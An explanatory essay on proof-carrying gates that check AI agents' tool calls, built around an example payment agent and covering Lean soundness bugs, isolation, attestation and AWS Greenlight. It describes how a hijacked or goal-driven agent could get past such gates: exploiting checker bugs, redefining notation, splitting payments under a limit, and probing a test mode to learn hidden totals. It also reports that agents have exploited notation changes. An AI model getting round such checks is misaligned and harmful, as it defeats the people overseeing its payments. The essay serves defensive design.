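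Any proof may rely on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. As in the 2002 web system, the gate can't let the requester add its own axioms, so it needs a list of permitted ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms, which cover treating equivalent statements as equal, choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and grouping objects into classes. Lean represents an unfinished step as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so listing a proof's axioms also reveals any gaps. A proof that relies on the result of running compiled code uses another axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. This axiom adds the compiler to the trusted base, and independent checkers can't recheck the proof.

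The guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A payment agent's proofs would all count as malicious.

To check proofs that may be malicious, the guide recommends Comparator, a tool built for competitions between AI provers. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the person who wants the proof writes the statement in one file, and the prover submits another. Comparator processes the submission in a sandbox, a restricted environment, because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. It then checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It can also run nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

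### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to defeat the gate, because every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that could prove "False" in Lean could also prove that paying a stranger 50,000 EUR stays within Dana's cap.

Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs between late July and mid-September 2026. People had found several of them with AI, including one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), this bug didn't affect Comparator, because the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel.

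A second bug did affect Comparator, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The kernel had not checked an argument that disappeared while it processed a data type.

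The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that getting past both checkers took two unrelated bugs. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel missed but failed to check a name elsewhere, and the disproof exploited both mistakes. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

Several checkers help less if they share code or ideas. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another checker, written in Lean itself, with proofs that parts of it are correct. That work had already exposed one soundness bug, but Lean4Lean also had the Collatz bug because its code for handling these data types was ported from the original kernel.

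The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness fixes, including the two from July, and notes that two of the five affect Comparator. The next release fixed three more, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and drew further conclusions from the list, so its answers could depend on the order of earlier questions. Nanoda caught the resulting exploits.
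- The kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda accepted this false proof too.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the software that supports running programs, could overflow and corrupt memory. The exploit needed a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, and it didn't affect kernels built without that runtime.

All three bugs required a deliberately constructed input, so an honest agent is unlikely to trigger one. A hijacked agent might look for such a bug, though, and being able to find difficult proofs probably helps with finding bugs in a checker. Stronger agents could therefore make proof-carrying systems more practical but also easier to attack.

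The developers had a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, and each fix makes the kernel harder to exploit. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several checkers to accept every proof, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. For Dana's cap, the gate could also add 1,300 + 690 + 20 itself as a backstop, since an exploit in Lean wouldn't affect that sum.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

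Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the statement it receives is the intended one. Readers can easily misjudge a statement too, as Rute (2025) showed in *A better Lean checker* with an example that redefines "+" on whole numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid because one times zero is zero, but Lean still displays the statement with a plus sign.

An agent could attack Dana's cap in the same way. It could redefine "+" to return its first number and then prove "1,300 + 690 + 20 ≤ 2,000", because the left side would equal 1,300. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs.

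To prevent this, the gate has to form the obligation itself. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend building it directly in the kernel's language, from the contract's fixed definitions and the recorded view. Any notation the agent introduces then has no effect on what the obligation means.

The gate should also avoid leaving definitions for the agent to fill in. Comparator's documentation gives the example of someone who wants to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for a statement P with a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to P. The prover can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial and uninformative.

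### Isolating the agent

The gate also needs protection from the agent whose calls it controls. Ciliberto and colleagues require isolation, meaning the agent can affect the world and the records only through calls the gate runs. This applies to every process working for the agent, and none of them may influence a tool while it runs. A typical setup puts the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no access to the gate's memory, files or passwords. Its only network connection, if it has one, goes to the company that runs its language model.

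Suppose Dana's agent also has the password for the company's online banking, and it pays someone 900 EUR directly. Actual commitments are now 2,200 EUR, although no call through the gate broke a rule. What fails depends on how the designers built the system:

- If the ledger still shows 1,300 EUR, it no longer describes the world.
- If the ledger imports the bank's transactions, it jumps to 2,200 EUR, a change that the tool model didn't allow for.
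- If the designers expand the model to include any payment the agent could make with the password, nobody can prove any call safe, because the agent might exceed the cap during that call.

With isolation in place, the company can replace the agent's language model without reconsidering what each tool may do. Some access outside the gate can also be acceptable. For example, Dana could give the agent a card with a fixed 50 EUR limit, as long as the ledger counted the whole 50 EUR as committed from the start.

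If the language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, even with isolation and a gate that checks every tool call. Dana's company would have to accept this or run the model on machines it trusts.

The gate also has unverified parts. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of Agenra in Lean, but they still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, as well as the Python code that translates policies, passes data to the core and invokes the tools. The separation between agent and gate depends on both using ordinary Python objects as intended. An agent that could run its own Python code in the same process might get around that separation.

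### Remote attestation

If someone else runs the gate, Dana's company needs to know that it is the agreed software. Remote attestation lets the hardware vouch for this. AMD's SEV-SNP is one such system, and the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The processor loads the gate into a protected area of memory and computes a fingerprint of the software.
2. Dana's company sends a new random number, so that the host can't reuse an old answer.
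3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects from the published source code.

The company then has evidence of which software the host started. That software may still have bugs, and someone has to confirm that the published source produces that fingerprint. The trusted base now also includes the chip's manufacturer and internal software.

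Physical attacks are a serious weakness of attestation. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for less than 1,000 USD, that reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. A host with such a key could sign a report for software it isn't running. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest host already has. Attestation therefore seems most useful when the host is a large cloud provider with little interest in a single contract, and less convincing when one of the parties owns the machine.

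### Proving compliance without revealing the evidence

The bank may want evidence that Aurora's payment complies, but Dana's company may not want to reveal its budget or who can approve payments. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true.

The company would first publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the hidden data without disclosing it. The public statement might then be, "the committed data contains a valid chain of signatures from Finance to this agent, a signed total c and a signed cap b, such that c + 600 + 20 ≤ b." Software translates that statement into a large system of equations whose unknowns include the credentials and the two amounts. The company uses its secret solution to compute a proof, and the bank checks the proof using only public information. Without a solution, producing a proof that passes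 should be practically impossible. The statement also has to identify this particular payment, or the company could reuse the proof.

The same technique would let the bank check a policy engine's decision without seeing the rules. The company could prove that the engine returned "allow" when run on the complete set of committed rules.

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) applies the technique to Lean as well, letting someone show that they have a Lean proof of a public statement without revealing the proof. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library, taking up to 4.5 minutes for each. A wait that long might be acceptable for a large transfer, but it would be slow for routine purchases.

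This privacy requires the bank to trust more, including the cryptography and the software that translated the check into equations. If the translation leaves out an equation, such as the one that verifies Finance's signature, the company could prove compliance without that signature. Some schemes also need a setup procedure that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. The signed total could also be wrong, and the bank is even less likely to notice because the total is hidden.

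### When the records are wrong

A proof also depends on coverage and fidelity. Coverage means that the tool model includes every state the real tool can reach. Fidelity means that the gate's records describe the world accurately, even while tools are running. Three failures show how these conditions differ.

Suppose Dana's company may pay a bank account only if a service has verified that the account belongs to the supplier. The service returns "verified" for the supplier, Aurora, without checking. The tool model allows for both "verified" and "not verified", so coverage holds. Whether fidelity holds depends on what the record means. If it means "the account belongs to Aurora", it may be false. If it means only "the service returned 'verified'", it is true, but a rule that relies on it protects Dana less than it seems to.

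Ciliberto and colleagues make the same distinction for hotel bookings. If the hotel later cancels, "the hotel confirmed this room" is still true, but "the hotel is holding this room" is not. Authenticating the message would prove that the hotel sent it, but not that the hotel will honour the booking.

Suppose a payment service charges a hidden fee. The company's ledger shows 1,300 EUR already committed, and the agent asks to pay a supplier 680 EUR. With the maximum fee of 20 EUR, the total is exactly 2,000 EUR, so the agent can prove that the payment complies. The bank then charges a 35 EUR fee. If the earlier commitments were all spent in full, the company has now spent 2,015 EUR.

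The ledger still shows 2,000 EUR, as the tool model predicted, so coverage holds but fidelity fails. If the ledger instead recorded what the bank actually charged, it would show 2,015 EUR. The model doesn't include that state, so coverage would fail.

For the ledger to work, Ciliberto and colleagues require that the amount charged for each payment be no more than the limit issued to the bank, and that this limit be no more than the amount reserved in the ledger. The company can enforce the second part through its own software, but the first depends on the bank. If the bank's terms allow a charge to exceed the limit by 15 EUR, the company has to reserve those 15 EUR in the ledger too.

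**A compromised address directory.** In Agenra's main example, an agent sends a report to Alice, whose address comes from a designated directory. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory could supply the wrong address even if the gate follows its rule correctly. In Dana's case, an attacker could change Aurora's bank details in the supplier directory, and the agent would pay the attacker without having been hijacked. Coverage can still hold, because the model may allow the directory to return any address. Fidelity fails because the record "this is Aurora's account" is false.

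Agenra stops using an address if a later lookup returns a different one. That would catch a directory that changed during the task, but not one that returned the same wrong address every time. A better safeguard would be to confirm new bank details with Aurora by phone, using a number from an older document.

### What went wrong in verified systems

These gaps have caused real bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems designed to make several computers work together reliably, whose developers had proved them correct. Through testing and code review, the team found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

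Most of the bugs were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The team found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that verification works where it applies, and that the connecting code deserves most of the testing. For Dana's payments, that includes the code that reads the bank's replies and updates the ledger.

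More recent cases look similar. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, an article discussed on Hacker News, reports two bugs involving a program verified in Lean, both outside what the proofs covered. One could make the program stop responding, which the specification hadn't ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

People can disagree about how much such bugs count against verification. In February 2026 a security firm published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which advertises its use of verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes CE Labs' reply that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. That may be true, but customers run the whole library, so a bug in either the verified or the unverified code can harm them.

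Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof can show that a system matches a model, but not that the model matches the world. The essay opens with a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm if the specification left out the moon.

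### Who answers for each assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues accept Smith's point, but they argue that the parties can still manage what remains unproved. They propose writing down every assumption before signing, together with the evidence for it and the party responsible. The parties can prove an assumption from more basic ones, have someone commit to maintaining it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. For Dana's payments, the list might include:

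| Assumption | Who could answer for it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only true statements | The gate's operator | Agreement between independent, up-to-date kernels |
| The agent can't reach the bank except through the gate | The gate's operator | A review of passwords and network access |
| The payment tool updates the ledger before it contacts the bank | The tool's developer | A proof about the tool's code |
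| The bank charges no more than the agreed limit | The bank | Its terms and past statements |
| The directory has Aurora's correct account | The purchasing department | Confirmation from Aurora |

This makes the system easier to maintain, because if the bank changes its fees, the company can see which guarantees depended on them. It also assigns each risk to someone who can act on it. Dana can't inspect the bank's software, but the bank can, and it can agree to refund any charge over the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could pay some refunds automatically when the bank's statements don't match the ledger.

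A promise to take responsibility is not evidence that the assumption is true, and some parties won't make one. Lean's licence, for example, disclaims liability for defects, so whoever runs the gate would bear any losses from a kernel bug. Compensation works only for losses that someone can detect and repay. The bank can return an excess fee of 15 EUR, but no payment can undo the disclosure if a gate lets an agent send a passport to a stranger.

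## Whether a proof explains a decision

A month after the agent pays Aurora 600 EUR, someone in Finance asks why the money went out. The stored proof explains this in one sense, since it derives permission for the payment from signed credentials and the ledger. But the person asking probably wants an explanation they can follow without knowing the logic, and turning the proof into one takes some work. They may also want to know why the agent chose to pay Aurora at all. The proof doesn't show this, because it would be the same whether the agent paid because an invoice was due or because it followed instructions in hidden text.

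### From a proof to two sentences

*The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) describes how to turn a proof into text. The method covers policies written in Datalog, a simple language in which each rule lists the conditions for one conclusion. As the engine evaluates a request, it links every conclusion to the rule and facts that produced it, forming a graph of the proof. If someone supplies a phrase for each kind of fact, software can generate an explanation from the graph.

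For Aurora, the nine-line derivation comes down to two credentials and the agent's signed request. The remaining lines only combine them, so a reader can do without those. The proof about the budget adds the total so far, the largest fee and the cap. Together they give:

> The agent could pay Aurora 600 EUR because Finance lets Dana make payments under 1,000 EUR and Dana lets the agent pay Aurora. With 1,300 EUR already committed and a fee of at most 20 EUR, the total could not exceed 1,920 EUR, which is within the 2,000 EUR cap.

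Each clause corresponds to a credential or record that a reader can look up. But the proof checker doesn't check the wording, which can mislead. The derivation ends in "Finance says pay Aurora 600 EUR". If the software rendered that as "Finance approved this payment", readers would assume that someone in Finance had looked at it, even though nobody had.

The short version also leaves out the certificates that match keys to people. Most readers won't need them, but anyone who suspects that a thief used Dana's key will, so the short version should link to the full proof.

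### Explaining a refusal

A refused payment has no proof to summarize, and policy engines have a similar gap. Cedar returns its decision with a list of the rules that determined it and any errors. The list would contain the permit rule for the 600 EUR payment, or the forbid rule if Aurora were suspended. For 690 EUR, the list would be empty because no rule applies. Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, can log each request's input, result and policy version. Someone can rerun the decision from the log, but the log doesn't show what would have changed the result.

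Nor does a failed attempt at a proof, as Becker and Nanz point out. They suggest using abduction, which means reasoning backwards from a conclusion to facts that would support it. Given a policy 𝒫 and a request P, abduction looks for sets of facts A such that

𝒫 ∪ A ⊢ P

In words, the request would succeed if the facts in A were added to the policy.

In one of their examples, a company has two rules for a shared folder:

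```
canRead(x, folder) ← isEmployee(x), inWorkgroup(x, WG23)
canRead(x, folder) ← isManager(x)
```

Alice has submitted a credential showing that she is an employee, but has forgotten the one for her workgroup. The search goes like this:

1. It tries the first rule. Alice's credential establishes that she is an employee.
2. Nothing establishes that she belongs to WG23, so the search assumes it and writes the assumption down.
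3. The rule's conditions now all hold, and the search returns one missing fact, that Alice is in WG23.
4. It tries the second rule in the same way and returns another possible missing fact, that Alice is a manager.

The system can then show Alice that either fact would have been enough. The policy owner chooses which kinds of fact the search may assume. The search discards any answer that only adds unnecessary facts to one it has already found.

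Delegation complicates this because there may be infinitely many answers. Suppose the company has written its delegation rules in Datalog, and Dana never signed the agent's delegation. Dana could delegate to the agent directly, to an assistant who delegates to the agent, or through a chain of any length. Becker and Nanz suggest returning the simplest answers first or setting a maximum number of missing facts. They also give a test that identifies many policies for which the search always finishes.

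An administrator can run the same search before anyone makes a request. In another example, a health service doesn't want patients to read their own psychiatric records without professional guidance. The search finds that a patient who is also a certified psychiatrist can get around this by consenting to being their own clinician. Because the search is complete for this policy, the administrator also learns that there are no other loopholes, provided nobody can reclassify psychiatric data as non-sensitive.

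Proof-carrying systems have an added difficulty, because a refusal may mean only that the agent didn't find a proof in time. A useful message would distinguish "this payment could take commitments to 2,010 EUR" from "the agent supplied no valid proof". Dana can respond to the first by raising the cap or delaying the payment, while the second is a problem for whoever runs the agent.

### What a helpful refusal gives away

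Suppose the company's auditor is secretly investigating Aurora, and the gate refuses a payment for that reason. If the refusal includes the reason, the agent may reveal it in an email to Aurora about the delay.

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) describes Know, a system designed to deal with this conflict. Know tells users how they could obtain access, but a second policy, the meta-policy, limits what it may reveal. It was intended for permissions that depend on conditions such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, where an unexplained refusal can confuse users. Know represents the access policy as a decision diagram, which tests yes-or-no conditions one after another until it reaches "allow" or "deny", and uses cost functions to choose what to suggest. Becker and Nanz object that this works only for policies with a fixed set of such conditions, which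 excludes delegation chains of unknown length.

How much can a company hide before the explanations become useless? Chowdary and Sural (2026), in *EXTree*, measured this for a system that arranges a policy as a tree and searches for the easiest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. They hid a growing share of the policy's conditions and counted how many refusals the system could still explain:

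| Share of conditions visible | Refusals with an explanation |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% or less | 0% |

The policy was synthetic, and a real company would choose what to hide instead of hiding a set percentage. Still, the result suggests that a company can keep a few sensitive conditions secret without making its reasons much less useful, but can't give useful reasons if it keeps most of its policy secret.

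Removing the explanations doesn't stop all leaks. *Information Flow in Credential Systems* (Becker, 2010) analyses probing attacks, in which someone works out confidential facts in a policy by submitting requests and observing the results. Suppose Dana hides the total committed from the agent, but the gate offers a test mode that checks a payment without making it. The agent could halve the range of possible totals with each test and find the exact number of whole euros after about eleven tests.

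The design by Ciliberto and colleagues avoids this leak. Their gate builds the obligation from the contract and the agent's view, both of which the agent already has, so a refusal caused by a failed proof reveals nothing about the hidden part of the state, whereas a refusal from an engine that reads the full ledger could.

### Office doors that check proofs

People have used proof-carrying authorization to open doors in daily life. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes Grey, software that lets a smartphone act as a key. The researchers were equipping more than 65 doors on two floors of offices. The phone connects by Bluetooth to a small computer in the door and must send it a proof that the phone's owner may enter. If a credential is missing, the phone can send a request for help to someone else's phone, and that person can delegate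 access on the spot.

In *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2007) report failures, misunderstandings and unintended uses during a trial of the system, Grey, in a university building. Vega (2009), in a set of course slides titled *Smart Phones*, lists 19 participants and about 19,500 logged access attempts over a year. After one lockout, a participant's requests fell from 28 to 7. Delegation sometimes took so long that people thought the system had broken. They also chose ways of delegating that they understood over more effective ones.

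None of these people needed an explanation of the logic. Someone standing at a locked door needs to know whether the phone is still working, whose permission it is waiting for and how long that might take. Dana probably needs similar information when a payment is late.

*A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008), a longer study with 29 users, compared the access rules people wanted with those they set up. Grey matched their wishes more accurately and securely than physical keys did. The comparison covered 244 rules, according to *Smart Phones* (Khasymski, 2009), another set of slides from the same course. Grey wrongly refused access in 13 cases, three of them because it couldn't notify the owner of a room. The keys did worse partly because people hid spares where others could find them.

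Sometimes the right explanation for a refusal is that the policy is wrong. In *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011) tried to find such errors before they locked anyone out. Their data were 10,911 attempts by 29 users to open 25 doors, and their program looked for patterns in past use. For example, if most people who use an office also use the lab, a new student in that office probably needs the lab too. The program would then ask someone who had granted similar access before to approve the change.

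To test the predictions, the researchers asked the people in charge of each door whom they would be willing to let in. With one reasonable choice of settings, the program found 58% of the access that these people intended to allow but hadn't yet set up. In a simulation, it removed the wait for 43% of the accesses that would otherwise have needed someone's approval first. Some patterns lead to bad suggestions. For example, a professor's students may all use the side door nearest the professor's office, and the program could then suggest giving office access to everyone who uses that door. The program therefore drops patterns whose suggestions people keep rejecting.

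Poor feedback can also make a policy less safe. Xu et al. (2017) trace many real security misconfigurations to system administrators who got around refusals by trial and error, and argue that inadequate feedback is a basic cause. If Dana's gate returned only "denied" for the 690 EUR payment, someone might raise the cap to 5,000 EUR to get the invoice paid, when raising it by 10 EUR would have been enough.

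None of these figures shows whether people understand an explanation of a decision. Chowdary and Sural compare their search strategies on six measures, such as search time and the difficulty of the suggested changes, but none tests a reader's understanding. In their healthcare dataset, the best strategies averaged 1.36 suggested changes per refusal. Such a list is short enough to read, but it can still be unhelpful. In their running example, one strategy's suggestion for an HR manager is to lower their security clearance, and another's is to move to the Finance department.

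### Can an agent repair a refused call?

Agents will read most refusal messages before any person does, and they can retry immediately. Whether a retry is useful or dangerous depends on what the agent changes first.

Repairing the proof is harmless because the statement the agent has to prove stays the same. A better proof can't make a forbidden payment acceptable unless the checker has a bug.

Obtaining a missing credential is nearly as safe, because somebody else has to sign it. *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, 2009) uses abduction to list every missing credential before contacting anyone, so that the requester can collect them all in a single pass. The 2002 web system discovered missing credentials one at a time. With the full list, an agent could ask Dana for a delegation and Purchasing for a supplier approval at the same time. It might still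 pester Dana into signing something without reading it, but Dana still makes the decision.

The danger is greatest when the agent can satisfy the gate by rewriting the call. In AWS's discount example, where the quantity comes from the model, a message that the order needs 50 items would give the model the number to write. If the gate rejects a 1,200 EUR payment to Aurora because Finance's credential covers only payments under 1,000 EUR, the agent could try two payments of 600 EUR. With no earlier commitments, both would fit under the cap, and each would have a valid proof. Finance may have set its limit so that a person would review larger payments.

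The agent needn't be hijacked to do this. An agent trying to get an invoice paid will look for a version of the payment that the gate accepts. Searching for the lowest-cost change makes the problem worse, because different changes are easy for an agent. Chowdary and Sural give a user's own attributes a high default cost, since an employee can't easily change role or department. An agent can change an amount or a payee instantly, so a search that set costs by the agent's effort would recommend those changes.

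It seems sensible, then, for the gate to tell the agent in detail about credentials that others must sign, but to send Dana, rather than the agent, the details of any refusal that the agent could get around by changing the call. The agent would be unable to make some useful repairs, such as correcting a mistyped amount. The company could also watch for a series of slightly different requests after a refusal. Punishing the agent for every refusal, as AgentCap does through its trust score, goes too far.

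### Proofs in an audit

In evidence-based audit, the system logs the proof behind each access so that someone can later work out who was responsible. *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, by Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, instead describes a system that requires no proof at the time of access. The parties act freely and keep secure logs, and an authority may later ask them to prove that they had permission. Each log entry records the action, the conditions that held at the time, and any obligations that came with it. For example, if people over 21 may buy a beer on condition that they pay 10 USD, the entry would record the purchase, the certified age and the payment.

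Their logic also assigns responsibility. If Bob gives Alice a permission, Alice can rely on it, and Bob has to show that he had the right to give it. An auditor who questioned the Aurora payment would start with the agent's operator, who would produce Dana's delegation. The auditor would then ask Dana, who would produce Finance's credential, and would stop there because Finance owns the budget. If Dana had no such credential, she would be responsible, not the operator.

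Cederquist and colleagues accept that this approach can't prevent violations, and it relies on the threat of tracing violators. That suits shared documents better than payments, since the threat may not deter a thief who would already have the money. Dana's company would therefore use the stored proofs to supplement the gate's checks.

An auditor can see from a stored proof which credentials a decision relied on. If the company discovers in December that someone stole Dana's key in October, it can search the proofs for that key and find every payment that depended on it. If it used a policy engine instead, it could remove Dana's credentials and rerun each decision to see which ones change.

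The two lists may differ. If Purchasing had also authorized the agent to pay Aurora, a payment whose proof used Dana's stolen key would appear in the search but not in the rerun, because the engine would still allow it without that key. An auditor would want the first list to know what to investigate and the second to know which payments had no other authorization.

A proof also shows only one way to justify the decision, and the agent chose it. An agent with a choice of credentials could always pick those from the least attentive manager, and a proof can include credentials that contribute nothing to its conclusion. Before blaming anyone named in a proof, the auditor should simplify it and check for other justifications. Refusals leave no valid proof, so an auditor who suspects the gate of blocking legitimate payments has to rerun the decisions.

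If Dana approved a payment by hand, the auditor should also check Wang's labels, which record whether a refusal would have stopped it. Blaming Dana for the approval makes little sense if the money would have gone out anyway.

Suppose the auditor is investigating the 990 EUR that the hijacked agent paid Aurora against a 600 EUR invoice. The agent had Dana's delegation and Dana had Finance's credential, so the proofs don't show anyone exceeding their authority. To learn why the agent asked for 990 EUR, the auditor needs the invoice and the text that the model read and wrote. The record of assumptions in Wang's certificate might help, although the agent's own software supplies it and a model can misreport what influenced it. If the record contains "the invoice total is 990 EUR", the auditor can compare that with the invoice and find the hidden text.

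## Whether the policy says what was meant

An auditor can find evidence of what went wrong with the 990 EUR payment, because the hidden text is still on the invoice. There may be no such evidence for the forged 600 EUR invoice from Aurora, which billed for goods that nobody ordered. Every proof for that payment is valid and the gate's records are accurate, so fidelity holds too, but the company still loses the money.

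This policy lacks adequacy, the condition that satisfying the written policy is enough to secure what its authors wanted. Write φ for the policy and G for what the authors wanted. The policy is adequate if

φ → G

holds in every situation that can arise. The proof attached to a payment establishes φ for that payment. It can't establish that φ implies G, because G is something like "we pay only what we owe", and nobody has put that into logic.

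The company could define a debt as an invoice that matches a signed purchase order and a signed delivery note, and a program could then test whether φ implies this definition. The forged invoice would be a counterexample, so the test would fail and the company would know to add a rule. But a warehouse clerk could sign for goods that never came, so someone would have to check whether the new definition captures what the company meant. Each revision would make fraud harder, but a person would always have to make this last check.

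### Three faults in a rulebook

A rulebook can go wrong in translation. Suppose Dana writes, "A payment over 500 EUR needs approval from Dana or the controller and a purchase order." Let D mean that Dana approves, K that the controller approves, and O that a purchase order exists. The sentence has two readings:

- D ∨ (K ∧ O), in which Dana's approval is enough alone
- (D ∨ K) ∧ O, in which every large payment needs a purchase order

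The two readings give different answers only when Dana approves a payment that has no purchase order. If Dana meant the stricter reading and the company loads the looser one, the agent can supply a valid proof for each payment Dana wanted to stop.

The forged invoice exposes an omission. The logical rules may faithfully translate every sentence Dana wrote, but Dana wrote nothing about goods arriving. Comparing the rules with the source document line by line won't reveal this, because the requirement is missing from both. Similarly, in Koomullil's file-management test, a dangerous action got through because no rule covered it.

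Sometimes a rule matches what the company intended, but the intention was a mistake. After the fraud, Dana's company might require a delivery note before every payment. A month later a machine breaks down, and the only supplier of the part wants payment before shipping it. The gate blocks the payment, and production stops for a week. The policy is adequate by the definition above because it secures what the company asked for, even though the company would have been better off with a different rule.

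### How AWS Greenlight builds a rulebook

AWS announced a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026 that helps companies write rules for agents and analyses the rules before they take effect. It is still in preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the team decides which connections to allow.
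2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as procedures, security standards, business data and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from the rules, flags conflicts between them and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team reviews each proposed change. It can see which scenarios and which recorded calls the change would block.
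5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent's own software, which checks every tool call against them.
6. Later, the team can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for approval.

The search for unintended paths is the most valuable part for Dana. Suppose the agent may edit suppliers' contact records and pay approved suppliers. If the contact record includes the bank account, the agent can change Aurora's account and then send Aurora's payment to a stranger. A reviewer who reads the permissions one at a time could easily approve both, because each looks harmless alone.

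Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers this kind of search a real advance. AWS's own AgentCore service already enforced rules outside the agent with Cedar, and Microsoft released a similar toolkit in April. Greenlight goes further by searching the orders in which an agent might call its tools for any that break a rule. Its rules can also depend on what has already happened in a task, so Dana's company could forbid payments to an account whose details changed during the same task.

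If the search finds a violating path, it returns that path as a counterexample. If it finds none, the result is a proof within the limits of the model, according to Dolejš in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

### AWS's argument for proof

AWS argues for proofs by pointing to the weaknesses of human review and testing. Most businesses have a person review critical decisions, but Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users think this defeats the purpose of automation. A proof covers every case in the model, including sequences of calls that tests miss because nobody thought of them.

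*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, calculated that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would succeed about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps. If errors are independent and a single one makes the job fail, the success rate is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This is a good reason not to rely on the agent alone. But a gate that blocks a wrong call prevents the harm and leaves the step undone, so the success rate improves only if the agent then finds the right call. The gate also catches only mistakes that break a rule. If an agent misreads Aurora's invoice and pays 560 EUR instead of 600 EUR, the payment is still within every limit in Dana's policy.

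Unlike the errors in Garman's calculation, a mistranslation in a rule gives the wrong answer every time the faulty part applies, so running the agent longer doesn't average it out. But someone who finds the mistake can correct it once for all future calls, which is rarely possible with a model's random errors.

The solver's proof covers all the scenarios in its model together rather than generalizing from one, and a team that adds a tool or changes a rule needs a new proof. Wheatley also reports a claim by AWS that overstates what a proof provides: once a policy holds in one scenario, companies can trust it in any other and need to test each rule only once.

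### Platzer's and Dickson's objections

André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, objects that a translation from English into logic can never be certain. A program can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with Dana's sentence about purchase orders, because the sentence has no formal meaning until somebody chooses one. A better language model would choose the intended reading more often, but nobody could prove that it had chosen correctly.

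Dickson accepts the translation but questions what it produces. Many companies keep their policies in folders or in the heads of a few long-serving employees, and nobody has recorded all the exceptions. Greenlight's language model can draft rules only from what the team gives it. Dickson concludes in CBINEWS that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right rulebook. In Dana's original policy, for example, the approved list and the spending cap don't conflict, but together they allow the forged invoice.

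AWS largely agrees. Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, told Dolejš that a proof applies only to the policies and the system that an organization has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. His concession carries some weight because he is promoting the product. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification expertise, have the opposite incentive but reach the same view. They argue in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model.

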